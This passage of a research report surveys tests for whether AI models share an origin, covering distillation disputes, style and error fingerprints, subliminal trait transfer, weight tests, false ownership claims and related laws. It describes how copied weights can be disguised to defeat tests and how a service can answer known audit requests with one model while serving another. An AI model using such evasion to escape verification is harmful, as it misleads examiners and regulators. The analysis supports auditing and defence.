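| GLM 5.2 | 12% | 28% | 11% | 54% |
| GLM 5.2 as Claude | 42% | 69% | 61% | 93% |
| Kimi K3 | 11% | 56% | 21% | 95% |
| Kimi K3 as Claude | 11% | 48% | 23% | 92% |

GLM's style changed a great deal, but partly away from Sonnet's. It used "I appreciate" and em dashes far more than Sonnet did, so the result looks more like a stereotype of Claude than a copy. Kimi's style hardly changed. Kimi was about as honest as Sonnet in these scenarios, but GPT-5.2 was too, so honesty doesn't identify Claude as Kimi's teacher. Berczi and Kim write that K3's use of Claude's name does not prove distillation, and their other measurements support that caution.

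### Traces of a teacher's style

Wadhwa and colleagues found in 2025 that a student model's outputs often contain identifiable traces of its teacher, according to *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that covers the models in the present dispute. The researchers collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models and asked five language models to name the developer of the model that wrote each text, without giving them a list of candidates.

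The three best detectors were Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They named the right developer for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of those from the other eight developers. Each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most texts by Grok 4.7, Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT. The Grok result is consistent with Elon Musk's testimony that xAI, which develops Grok, "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

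A detector may attribute a text to Claude simply because its training data included too little of the real author's writing. This could explain why Fable 5.2 switched to Claude with Kimi K3, after correctly linking 93% of Kimi K2.5 texts and 77% of Kimi K2.6 texts to Moonshot. K3 came out in July 2026 and Fable 5.2's training data ends in June, so that data may have contained little or nothing written by K3.

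Desai and colleagues therefore examined the detectors' reasons. For most open-weight models that the detectors mistook for Claude, the explanations mentioned few of Claude's distinctive traits, so the detectors were probably guessing. For K3 and GLM-5.3, however, all three detectors noted a dry wit also found in Claude's texts, and some noted similar endings or punctuation. A separate statistical analysis found the same shift towards Claude's style, so guessing is a less likely explanation for these two models.

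It is harder to explain why Berczi and Kim found so little of Claude's style in K3. The two studies used different kinds of text and different Claude models, and a student may resemble its teacher in short stories but not in answers about honesty. Berczi and Kim also chose their features by hand. Any resemblance in fiction would be a side effect, since Moonshot's exchanges with Claude reportedly concerned coding, computer vision and tool use.

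K3's resemblance to Claude could still come from text on the web or from a dataset of Claude's answers bought from someone else. An examiner could test the web-text explanation with control models trained on equally recent web text by developers who had not distilled Claude. If these models resembled Claude as much as K3 does, the style would be no evidence of distillation. In August 2026, The Indian Express reported that researchers had found similarities between K3's outputs and the hidden reasoning of American models, but they too said their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

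### Errors that two models share

Kuai and colleagues compared models' mistakes instead of their style. They gave 18 models from six families 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biology and psychology, and looked for pairs that failed together more often than the difficulty of the questions would explain. The difficulty *d*ₜ of question *t* is the share of the other 16 models that get it wrong. From this they estimate the probabilities *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ that models *i* and *j* will fail. The null hypothesis is that the two models' failures are independent among questions of equal difficulty. Their first measure, the behavioural entanglement index, is

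BEI = (1/*T*) Σ (1 − *d*ₜ)ʷ (*Y*ᵢ*Y*ⱼ − *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ).

*T* is the number of questions, *Y* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a larger *w* gives more weight to easy questions. Suppose a quarter of the other models fail on a question, and the two models being compared have failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. With *w* = 1, if both fail, the question adds 0.75 × (1 − 0.02) = 0.735 to the sum. On a hard question, where three quarters of the others fail and the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, it adds 0.25 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.11 if both fail.

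The second measure, cumulative information gain, uses only the questions that both models get wrong, and tests whether they give the same wrong answer unusually often. If πₖ is the estimated share of wrong answers that go to option *k*, two independent models agree with probability *c* = Σ πₖ². A match adds (−ln *c*)(1 − *c*) to the sum. With four equally popular wrong options, *c* is 0.25 and a match adds 1.04. If one option attracts 70% of the wrong answers and the others 10% each, *c* is 0.52 and a match adds only 0.31. For both measures, the p-value comes from simulating models that satisfy the null hypothesis.

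Significant links appeared within families, such as Llama, and between competitors' models. One group consisted of GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and another of DeepSeek V2.5, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen 1.5. Kuai and colleagues say that their method doesn't establish the cause of these links. A low p-value here means that two models' errors are related, whereas in a weight test it is evidence that the models' weights had related starting values.

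Accuracy alone could explain some of these links. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated between accurate models and between models with the same developer or base architecture. It notes that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the truth. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two accurate models would both choose the right answer and be marked wrong. Kuai and colleagues estimate the popularity of each wrong option from the other models' answers, but many of those models are weaker, so the baseline may not fully correct for these effects. Shared errors are therefore weak evidence of distillation unless equally accurate models without access to the suspected teacher make fewer of the same errors.

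Shared errors matter even without distillation, because developers often use one model to check another's answers. Kuai and colleagues tested three models as judges and found that a judge's approval was less reliable for models whose errors resembled its own, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 for both measures. Choosing judges with independent weights doesn't solve this. Giving less weight to related judges raised accuracy from 84.7% under majority voting to 88.2%, but weighting judges by accuracy alone reached 88.1%.

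### Subliminal learning

Sometimes a student can acquire a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Remove any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
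3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student answers "cat" much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found that this happens mainly when the teacher and student share a base model.

A short calculation suggests why a shared base might matter. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this change with Δ is proportional to

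Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The step therefore doesn't lead away from the teacher, and usually leads towards it, even if the input is a list of numbers. The argument fails for a student with separate starting values, because no small Δ connects the two models. It also covers only a single step, and it assumes that the trait comes from changed weights, while the teacher in the experiment above merely received an instruction.

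Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by adding the product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix instead of changing every weight freely. The rank is the width of these narrow matrices. In one experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, 8.9% of replies mentioned wolves before training. After training, the share was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. At rank 32, removing the system prompt used in training reduced the share from 50.4% to 12.9%. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

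Their title calls subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, but developers use LoRA widely, so the effect could still matter in practice. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so the explanation is also untested for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably.

If a shared base makes this transfer possible, common origin matters for safety as well as ownership. A developer might use one fine-tune of Qwen to write training data for another and remove every visible sign of an unwanted behaviour from the data, yet still pass the behaviour on. A weight test could show the developer that the two models are related. Using a teacher with separate starting values would probably reduce this risk, but the student could still learn any unwanted behaviour visible in the data.

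### Is distillation misappropriation?

American companies object both to how their rivals got access and to what they took. Anthropic says the accounts were fraudulent and broke its terms of service, while Google calls extracting a model's abilities a form of intellectual property theft. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its work. Anthropic and the security agencies still call distillation a legitimate technique, and companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

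China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the agencies' September accusation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. In the United States, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called distillation an important principle of the open-source ecosystem and warned that restricting it would put the country at a disadvantage.

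Critics also accuse the American companies of a double standard. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. Anthropic had earlier told the US Copyright Office that training on copyrighted works is lawful because the training analyses statistical relationships between words. A company that trains on Claude's answers could make much the same argument.

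That comparison weakens the claim that distillation is theft more than it weakens the complaint about access. If Anthropic's records are accurate, the companies used fraudulent accounts and broke terms they had accepted, whatever Anthropic did with books. But the complaint about access depends on those records, which outsiders can't check, and similarities between the finished models can't replace them as evidence.

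## What deliberate manipulation does to a test result

A weight test finds a distilled student independent when the student has its own starting values. A developer who copied weights may seek the same result by altering the copy until a test no longer links it to its source. Someone can also prepare a reference model or a set of questions that makes a rival's independent model look like a copy.

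### What each test withstands

The ways of altering a copy fall into five classes:

- Rearrangement changes the weights but leaves the outputs the same.
- Further training changes the weights gradually.
- A changed architecture has parts that someone removed, added or resized, as in pruning.
- Changed behaviour means that the model acts differently in one area, such as refusing harmful requests.
- Altered serving covers what happens between the model and its users, such as prompt templates and sampling settings.

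People make most of these changes for ordinary reasons. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A test that relies on refusals therefore has to work on models whose refusals have changed, even if nobody is trying to manipulate the result.

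The table shows which changes each test withstands, according to its authors. Altered serving matters only for tests that query a running service, and rearrangement can't affect those tests.

| Test | Withstands, according to its authors | Known weaknesses | Checks by other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained tests of Zhu and colleagues | Further training | Rearrangement; changed architecture | Unclear |
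| Activation matching, also by Zhu and colleagues | Rearrangement; further training; changed architecture | Missed three blocks of a heavily pruned model | Zhang and Goldstein linked two of the same pruned models by another method |
| HuRef | Reordering; further training | Other rearrangements; very long training; pruning | Tang and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues; Xu and Sheng |
| REEF | Reordering; further training; pruning | Unrelated models can also score high | Tang and colleagues; Xu and Sheng |
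| MDIR | Rearrangement; further training; changed architecture | Found no link soon after new embeddings replaced the old ones | Unclear |
| TrFP | Reordering; further training; pruning | Lower scores for merged models | Unclear |
| Refusal vectors | Further training; merging | Changed safety behaviour; pruning | Unclear |
| Next-token agreement | Further training | Altered serving | Qiu and colleagues; Zhang, Safronov and Martin |
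| Stemma | Further training; altered serving | Models that handle multiple-choice questions badly | Unclear |
| Planted fingerprints | Further training, merging and pruning, in the newest design | The same changes, in many other designs | Xu and Sheng, for two older designs |

The outside checks mostly used ordinary derived models. On the 48 models where HuRef and REEF made no mistakes, Xu and Sheng also tested two planted fingerprints. Instructional Fingerprinting worked in only 52.1% of cases and Chain & Hash in only 58.3%. These figures are useful for searching public models, but they give little information about a copy that someone has altered to avoid detection.

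### Known and unknown changes

HuRef's score withstands reordering, but not the wider class of rearrangements that Zhu and colleagues applied to Llama 2 7B and two of its fine-tunes. Before the rearrangements, the fine-tunes scored at least 0.988 on each of HuRef's three terms. Afterward, the rearranged models scored between 0.03 and 0.16, which overlaps the range of −0.01 to 0.13 for independent models.

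Zhu and colleagues conclude that HuRef's scores hardly distinguish disguised copies from independent models. That is true at the usual thresholds, but the overlap comes from only one of the three terms. On each of the other two, all three disguised copies scored higher than all three independent models. Chance alone would produce this separation on a given term one time in 20, so a better baseline might still recover some evidence from HuRef.

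Experiments with known changes can't establish how well a test will handle unknown ones. If a test survives 100 changes drawn at random from some collection, it probably fails on fewer than 3% of the changes in that collection. But a copier doesn't choose at random, and needs only one change that works, which can be reused on the next model. Since nobody can list every output-preserving change, Zhu and colleagues retrained single layers to simulate a determined opponent.

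A theoretical guarantee would need a definition of what the copier may do, such as any change that lowers the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and a proof that the test detects the copy after every such change. The test would also need a proven false positive rate, which is hard to combine with guaranteed detection. The constrained tests get their exact p-values from the random order of the hidden units, and a copier can destroy that order.

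One could instead look for a test that no output-preserving change can affect. The result of such a test could depend only on the models' outputs, so it couldn't distinguish a copy from a separately trained student that imitated the source perfectly, even though the student would be independent by the definition based on starting values. A guarantee of this kind would therefore also need an assumption about how closely separately trained models can resemble each other. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether exact p-values are possible in the unconstrained setting.

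A weaker guarantee might be enough in practice, such as a proof that defeating a test costs about as much as training a new model. Copying a model without detection would then save no money.

### Why a match is stronger evidence than no match

The case for treating the two results differently has five steps:

1. If two models are independent and the reference model meets the assumptions of the permutation test, the p-value falls below a threshold of 0.001 only about once in a thousand comparisons.
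2. This holds whatever the suspect's developer did, because the theorem assumes nothing else about the suspect. A tiny p-value is therefore strong evidence of a shared origin even if the developer is hostile.
3. A developer who copied a model can rearrange its weights cheaply and without changing its outputs. The constrained tests then give p-values like those of an independent model.
4. Honest developers and copiers who altered their copies therefore both get large p-values. A large p-value is evidence of independence only to the extent that copiers leave their copies unaltered.
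5. If a rule accepts "no match found" as proof of separate training, a copier who alters the weights passes and one who doesn't fails. The rule rewards alteration.

An example shows the size of the difference. Suppose that one suspect model in ten is a copy, that the test always detects unaltered copies, and that altered copies match only as often as independent models do. With a threshold of 0.001, the probability that a suspect is a copy changes as follows:

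| Share of copies that someone altered | Probability of copying after a match | Probability of copying after no match |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 10% | 99.0% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 98.2% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 95.7% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

A match remains convincing even when most copiers alter their models. But if 80% of them do, finding no match only lowers the probability of copying from 10% to 8.2%. In this example, the odds of copying after no match are the original odds multiplied by the share of copiers who alter their models.

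The share of developers who disguise a copied model depends on motive and means. A company that openly builds on a model under a permissive licence has no reason to disguise it, so if a test found no match for a particular component, that would be good evidence that the component is new. A company that would lose public funding if an examiner found a copy has a strong reason to disguise it. Rearranged weights seem to be rare among public models, but that is a poor guide to such cases because most of those models' developers had nothing to gain by hiding their origin.

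An examiner can catch more copies by adding tests. If activation matching detects most rearranged copies, the first column of the table becomes the share of copies that both tests miss, which should be smaller. Nobody knows how much smaller, and the share could grow once a rule makes it profitable to defeat the tests.

Rearrangement can itself leave evidence. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the hidden units in their places, so if activation matching links two models but the constrained tests do not, the weights have probably been reordered. That could help show intent, but the examiner would first have to rule out innocent causes, such as a file converter that reorders weights.

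A match can also be misleading. Two developers might have used the same starting values, or the accuser might have tampered with the reference model.

### False accusations

Most work on model ownership tries to stop a thief from escaping detection. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers a dishonest accuser instead. It studies tests for image classifiers in which the accuser gives a judge a set of images, each paired with an unusual answer that only the accuser's model and its copies should produce. The judge runs the suspect model on the images and upholds the claim if enough of its answers match the accuser's.

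A dishonest accuser can choose images that mislead almost any model trained for the same task, so that independent models give the supposedly secret answers too. Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 ownership schemes and tried this attack on six of them. In one experiment, the accused model differed from the accuser's in design and training images. It still gave the accuser's answers for 69% to 94% of the images in the five schemes that count matching answers. The sixth scheme, which uses another measure, also failed.

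The judge chooses how many answers must agree. A lenient judge can set the threshold at the highest score among known independent models, and a strict judge can set it at the lowest score among known copies. A third option is to average the two groups' scores. With the average, the false claims succeeded against all six schemes on every dataset. Liu and colleagues write that only one scheme resisted under the strict threshold, but their figures show that a second also did on one set of images, where an independent model scored 69.3% against a threshold of 76%. A strict threshold also makes it easier for a real copy to escape detection.

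They also made a false claim against Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service whose design and training data they didn't know. Its answers matched theirs for about 68% of the images, enough to pass even the strict threshold. Each image had only two possible answers, though, so agreement was less surprising than it would have been with more.

*FIT-Print* (2025) found the same weakness in three other query-based methods. After the attack, independent models seemed about as close to the accuser's model as real copies were, or closer.

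A weight test needs a reference file that predates the suspect model's starting values, so that the accuser can't have reordered the file's hidden units to match the suspect's. The accuser can prove the file's age by publishing, with a reliable date, a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

The theorem requires assumptions about the training of only one model, and the examiner can choose the suspect for that role and shuffle its units instead of the reference's. If the suspect is innocent and its developer used an ordinary training method, its units are in random order relative to any file that already existed. The theorem therefore protects the accused even if the accuser arranged the reference strangely. For the tests that match units by their weights, swapping the models' roles doesn't change the p-value, because listing the same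 pairs from the other model's side leaves the Spearman correlation between the list of partners and the original order unchanged.

An accuser who runs 20 unrelated tests with a threshold of 0.01 has an 18% chance of at least one match with an independent model. Trying several layers, sets of prompts or versions of the reference model and reporting only the best result also makes a false match more likely. The examiner should therefore choose the test, threshold and components to compare, and record them with a date, before anyone sees a result.

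For tests that use questions, showing that the questions predate the accused model isn't enough to prevent false claims. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, false claims succeeded even though the accuser had committed to the images before the accused model existed. They recommend that the judge generate the questions or check the accuser's. The judge can check them by training several independent models and rejecting any evidence that would also count against those models. An accuser might learn to get around this by making many claims, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims or charge for them.

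For any fingerprint taken from a finished model, the judge can wait until a dispute arises to generate the questions, so only the model itself needs an early date. This doesn't work for a planted fingerprint, because the owner has to add it before releasing the model.

The accused can do less to protect themselves. When Liu and colleagues trained a classifier to resist misleading images, its agreement with the accuser fell from 94.3% to 32.5%, but its accuracy also fell, from 86.3% to 83.1%. Such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

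### Records and proofs of training

Since a large p-value is weak evidence of independence, a developer accused of copying needs positive evidence of how the model was trained. One method, proof-of-learning, uses intermediate versions of the model saved during training and the data used to get from each version to the next. The examiner loads one saved version, repeats the training steps and checks that the result agrees with the next version. A complete set of records covers the whole of training, from the random starting values to the finished model.

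Repeating every stage of training would take about as much compute as the original run, so an examiner would normally check only a sample. Suppose a copier has invented one of 1,000 stages, in which random weights suddenly turn into the copied model. Ten random checks would find that stage only 1% of the time, so the examiner should also check the stages with the largest changes in the weights. If the copier spread the transition over 200 stages to avoid a conspicuous jump, ten random checks would find at least one of them 89% of the time.

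Rerunning a training step rarely gives exactly the same result, because chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order. The examiner therefore has to tolerate small differences, which a forger can exploit to some extent.

Liu and colleagues list three problems with using proof-of-learning to settle ownership. It fails if a thief makes even minor changes to the stolen model, it can't stop someone who will pay as much as the original training cost, and other researchers have forged valid records for less. The first matters less when a developer only has to show where its own model came from. The second isn't serious, since a copier who pays the full cost of training saves nothing. The third is the main problem, because cheaper forgery makes copying worthwhile again.

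In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that a developer ran a stated training program without anyone having to repeat it. Liu and colleagues considered using such proofs to check an accuser's evidence, but judged that a proof covering the training would be "overwhelmingly expensive".

An easier precaution is to publish hashes of saved versions during training. If a version that clearly shares weights with the finished model is older than the alleged source, the developer can't have copied that source, so a tiny p-value between those two versions supports the developer. But the developer supplies both files and could reorder a copied model to match an old version of something else. Repeating some of the training that led from one to the other would help to rule this out. Hashes published during training would also have strengthened the evidence from the saved versions that Upstage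 showed in the Solar dispute. They are less useful if the alleged source was already public when training began.

### Checking that the tested weights are the deployed ones

A test result applies only to the files the examiner tested. With an open-weight model, the examiner can publish the tested file's hash, and anyone who downloads the model can check that their copy has the same hash. If the developer also releases a compressed version, its hash will differ. The examiner then has to repeat the compression and compare the result with the released file, or test the compressed file separately.

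Customers of a hosted service can't hash the model's weights because they never see them. An examiner with a copy of the tested model can use the equality test of Gao and colleagues to compare that model's text with the service's. A mismatch can have innocent causes. A match is evidence only about the requests the examiner sent, and a company that recognised those requests could answer them with the tested model while giving customers a different one.

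Unannounced requests that resemble ordinary traffic make manipulation harder. Suppose a company uses different weights for 10% of requests, and the examiner can tell which model produced each answer. An examiner who sends 50 requests at random would then miss the substitution only 0.5% of the time. Real checks need more requests, because a single answer rarely identifies a model with certainty.

Comparing outputs cannot reliably show whether a company rearranged the weights before submitting them. The submitted and deployed files would behave the same, apart from tiny rounding differences, but a constrained test on the submitted file would find no match with the source. An examiner should therefore take the file directly from the machines that run the service, or add a test that still works on rearranged weights.

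An inspector with access to those machines can compute the hash of the weights there. Some chips can also sign a statement about the software they have loaded, which could let an outsider check remotely. This works only if that software measures the weights correctly, and the outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Xu and Sheng propose a way to check a model's fingerprint while its weights stay secret. The owner would publish a short code derived from the fingerprint, along with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the code came from the owner's weights without revealing them. The proposal is theoretical, and the proof would cover only the weights the owner chose to use. The owner would still have to show that the same weights produce the service's answers, and show it again after each model update.

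## Where laws, licences and public programmes depend on a model's origin

A weight test can show that two models share an origin, but most rules on modified models also depend on who did the extra training, how much computing it took, or what the model can do afterwards. Some rules give developers a reason to hide a model's parent, and others a reason to name it.

### The European Union's one-third rule

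The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and markets it under its own name, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

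Most fine-tuning stays below this threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A modifier who exceeds it has to document only the modification, not the whole model. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. The law firm dates the guidelines to April 2026, while the Commission's own page gives 18 July 2025, so they may have been revised later.

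Whether a company passes the threshold can depend on how much of the training it did itself, as the mathematics model Llemma shows. Llemma is descended from Llama 2, and by Zhu and colleagues' count, the training after Llama 2 used 37.5% as many tokens as Llama 2's own training. Compute is roughly proportional to tokens for a model of unchanged size, so an outside company that did all this later training would have passed the threshold. But Meta did most of it when it made Code Llama. Llemma's developers added about 200 billion tokens, roughly 8% of the tokens the model had already received. The example is only an illustration, because Llama 2 7B falls slightly below the 10²³ operations at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A weight test would link Llemma to Llama 2 but couldn't show who had done the training.

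Read literally, the rule also allows a model to change a great deal without getting a new provider. If three companies in turn each trained the model further, using 30% of the original compute, the final model would have had 90% more training compute than the original, but none of the three would have passed the threshold.

A different rule applies when a company modifies its own model. The European Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of a large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. It mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A small student that a company distils from its own large model might therefore count legally as the same model, even if the student was trained from fresh starting values and a weight test showed the two to be independent.

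### Who gains from hiding a parent

Under the one-third rule, a company that has made a small change to another company's model benefits from naming the parent, because otherwise it would seem to be the provider of a new model. It therefore has no reason to disguise the weights, and its claim would be doubtful if a constrained test found no match with the parent.

The incentive can reverse for the most advanced models. The Commission presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose an original model used 2 × 10²⁵ operations and another company modifies it with a further 8 × 10²⁴, or 40% of the original amount. That company becomes the provider of the modified model, which the Commission also presumes to carry systemic risk. If the company claimed to have trained the model from scratch with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, the model would seem to fall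 below the threshold. A weight test could expose the false claim, unless the company had disguised the weights well enough.

The threshold also depends on the parent's identity, because it is normally one third of the parent's training compute. If a modifier can't find out or estimate that compute, the Commission sets the threshold at one third of 10²⁵ operations for a parent with systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ for any other. For a parent without systemic risk that used 6 × 10²⁴ operations, this fixed threshold is 60 times lower than the normal one. Identifying the parent could therefore spare a modifier the duties of a provider, if the parent's developer has published enough information to estimate its compute.

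No independence test measures how much compute was used to modify a model. HuRef's scores for descendants of Llama 2 fell as the further training got longer, so weight similarity roughly indicates how much training took place. But the learning rate and vocabulary changes also affect such scores. A regulator who needs to know whether a modification used 30% or 40% of the original compute will have to rely on training logs or bills.

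The thresholds may change too. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its 2023 compute threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

### Adding up compute in California and New York

California's SB 53 imposes transparency duties on developers of "frontier models", general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding model.

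Suppose company A trains an open-weight model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and company B trains it further with 3 × 10²⁵. Neither amount reaches 10²⁶, but together they come to 1.1 × 10²⁶. If company B claimed to have trained its model from scratch, a regulator would count only 3 × 10²⁵. A weight test that linked the two models would show that this count left out a large part of the training.

Company B might still not be a "frontier developer". The law applies this term only to someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the definition, and company B used less than a third of that amount. But one could argue that the definition expressly includes the original training run, whoever paid for it. The wording supports either reading, and an independence test can't show which is correct.

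Developers also have to publish a report when they release a substantially modified version of a frontier model. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on the bill, says this duty is clear when the original developer changes its own model, but not when someone unaffiliated does. The enacted text doesn't expressly specify who must have made the modification. It also lets each large developer describe how it decides when a modification is substantial, so two companies could make the same change and reach different conclusions.

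The California Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Among other factors, it must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model or developer is covered. Outsiders can check ancestry fairly well when the weights are public, since anyone can compare two files. Compute is harder to verify because they usually depend on the developer's own figures.

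According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered any model derived from a frontier model through knowledge distillation. An early text from the New York State Senate defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. That rule could have covered a student model whose weights were independent of its teacher's.

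The definitions in the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act match California's on compute but don't mention distillation or the compute used to train a teacher. The act now covers a distilled student only if its own training, including the training of any model it was built on, used more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

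### Licences with duties for derivatives

Many open-weight licences set conditions on models built from the licensed one. Under Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, anyone who distributes a derivative must include a copy of the licence and prominently display the words "Built with Llama". A developer who uses Llama or its outputs to create, train or improve another model, and then distributes that model, must start its name with "Llama". Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out need a separate licence from Meta.

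If a model is a fine-tuned or pruned copy of Llama, a weight test can supply most of the evidence Meta would need. The naming duty also covers models trained only on Llama's answers, so a finding of independent weights would not clear a developer of breaching it. Meta would need evidence of distillation in that case.

A model can also inherit licence conditions through several rounds of fine-tuning. If company B fine-tunes Llama and company C fine-tunes company B's model, company C may never have downloaded anything from Meta. A weight test would still link company C's model to Llama, which is useful if company B removed the licence notices. The test wouldn't show whether company C knew about the licence.

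Origin also affects duties under EU law, because the AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation requirements. The European Commission does not accept a licence as open source for this purpose if it limits use to research or imposes restrictions above a certain number of users. Llama's 700-million-user condition seems to be such a restriction. A developer who builds on Llama, removes its name and releases the result under an unrestricted licence is offering rights that only Meta can grant. Testing the model's weights for Llama origin could therefore undermine the developer's claim to the exemption and reveal a breach of Llama's licence.

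A model's licence can also determine who is responsible for it. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider, even if it has not modified the model. A regulator applying this rule has to know which model is inside the product, but an outsider may have access only to the product's outputs.

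### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Its announcement did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Users soon found an internal model name containing "kimi". Cursor then confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger said leaving Kimi out of the announcement was a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI.

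Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute spent on Composer 2 went into its base model, Moonshot's Kimi, and the rest into Cursor's own training. If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, which is nine times the EU's one-third threshold. Cursor would then count as the provider of the modified model when offering it in the EU, even though the model started from Moonshot's weights.

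Kimi K2.5's licence requires very large commercial users to display the model's name prominently in their products. The partnership may have had its own terms, so the missing name doesn't prove a breach, but the case shows how hard it would be for an outsider to enforce such a condition. The evidence of Composer 2's origin came from a name that someone had forgotten to remove. Cursor offers Composer 2 as a service and has not published its weights, so nobody outside the company could have run a weight test. An output test would have had to detect Kimi after extensive further training, through a product that adds its own instructions to every request.

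### South Korea's "from scratch" criterion

The South Korean government had to decide how much developers could borrow from other models when building one with public support. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, for its sovereign foundation model programme. The programme was for domestic models whose developers had done the work themselves, from design to pre-training, and it excluded derivatives made by fine-tuning foreign models.

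The ministry announced the results of its first evaluation on 15 January 2026, two weeks after the accusation that Upstage's Solar was derived from GLM. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced. NC AI was eliminated because of its scores. Naver Cloud scored well enough to advance, but the ministry found that its model failed the independence requirement because it used the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen.

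The ministry accepted that developers around the world use open-source components, but held that a developer must at least initialize the weights from scratch and then train them. This is close to Zhu and colleagues' definition of independence, applied to each component. An encoder trained from scratch with the same design as Qwen's would meet the ministry's minimum condition, but one that used Qwen's weights would fail it even if everything else in the model was new.

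This rule suits an independence test better than any other considered here, because an examiner can test each component separately. Naver had admitted the borrowing, so the harder question was one of policy, whether one borrowed component should disqualify the whole model.

The criterion works better as a check on whether a team has done the training itself than as a measure of independence from other countries. If the programme's aim is to keep control of important technology, a borrowed encoder with a permissive licence may be harmless, because the owner can't take back weights that Naver has already downloaded. A freshly trained model could depend more on foreign companies if its developer distilled it from an American service. But a team that has never trained an encoder may be unable to replace or improve a borrowed one when the foreign supplier stops publishing new versions.

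A weight test also covers only part of the criterion, because it can't show who designed the architecture (the complaint about SK Telecom's settings) or where the training data came from. The ministry would have to examine training records as well, because a developer could have disguised copied weights.

### When a related model needs a new evaluation

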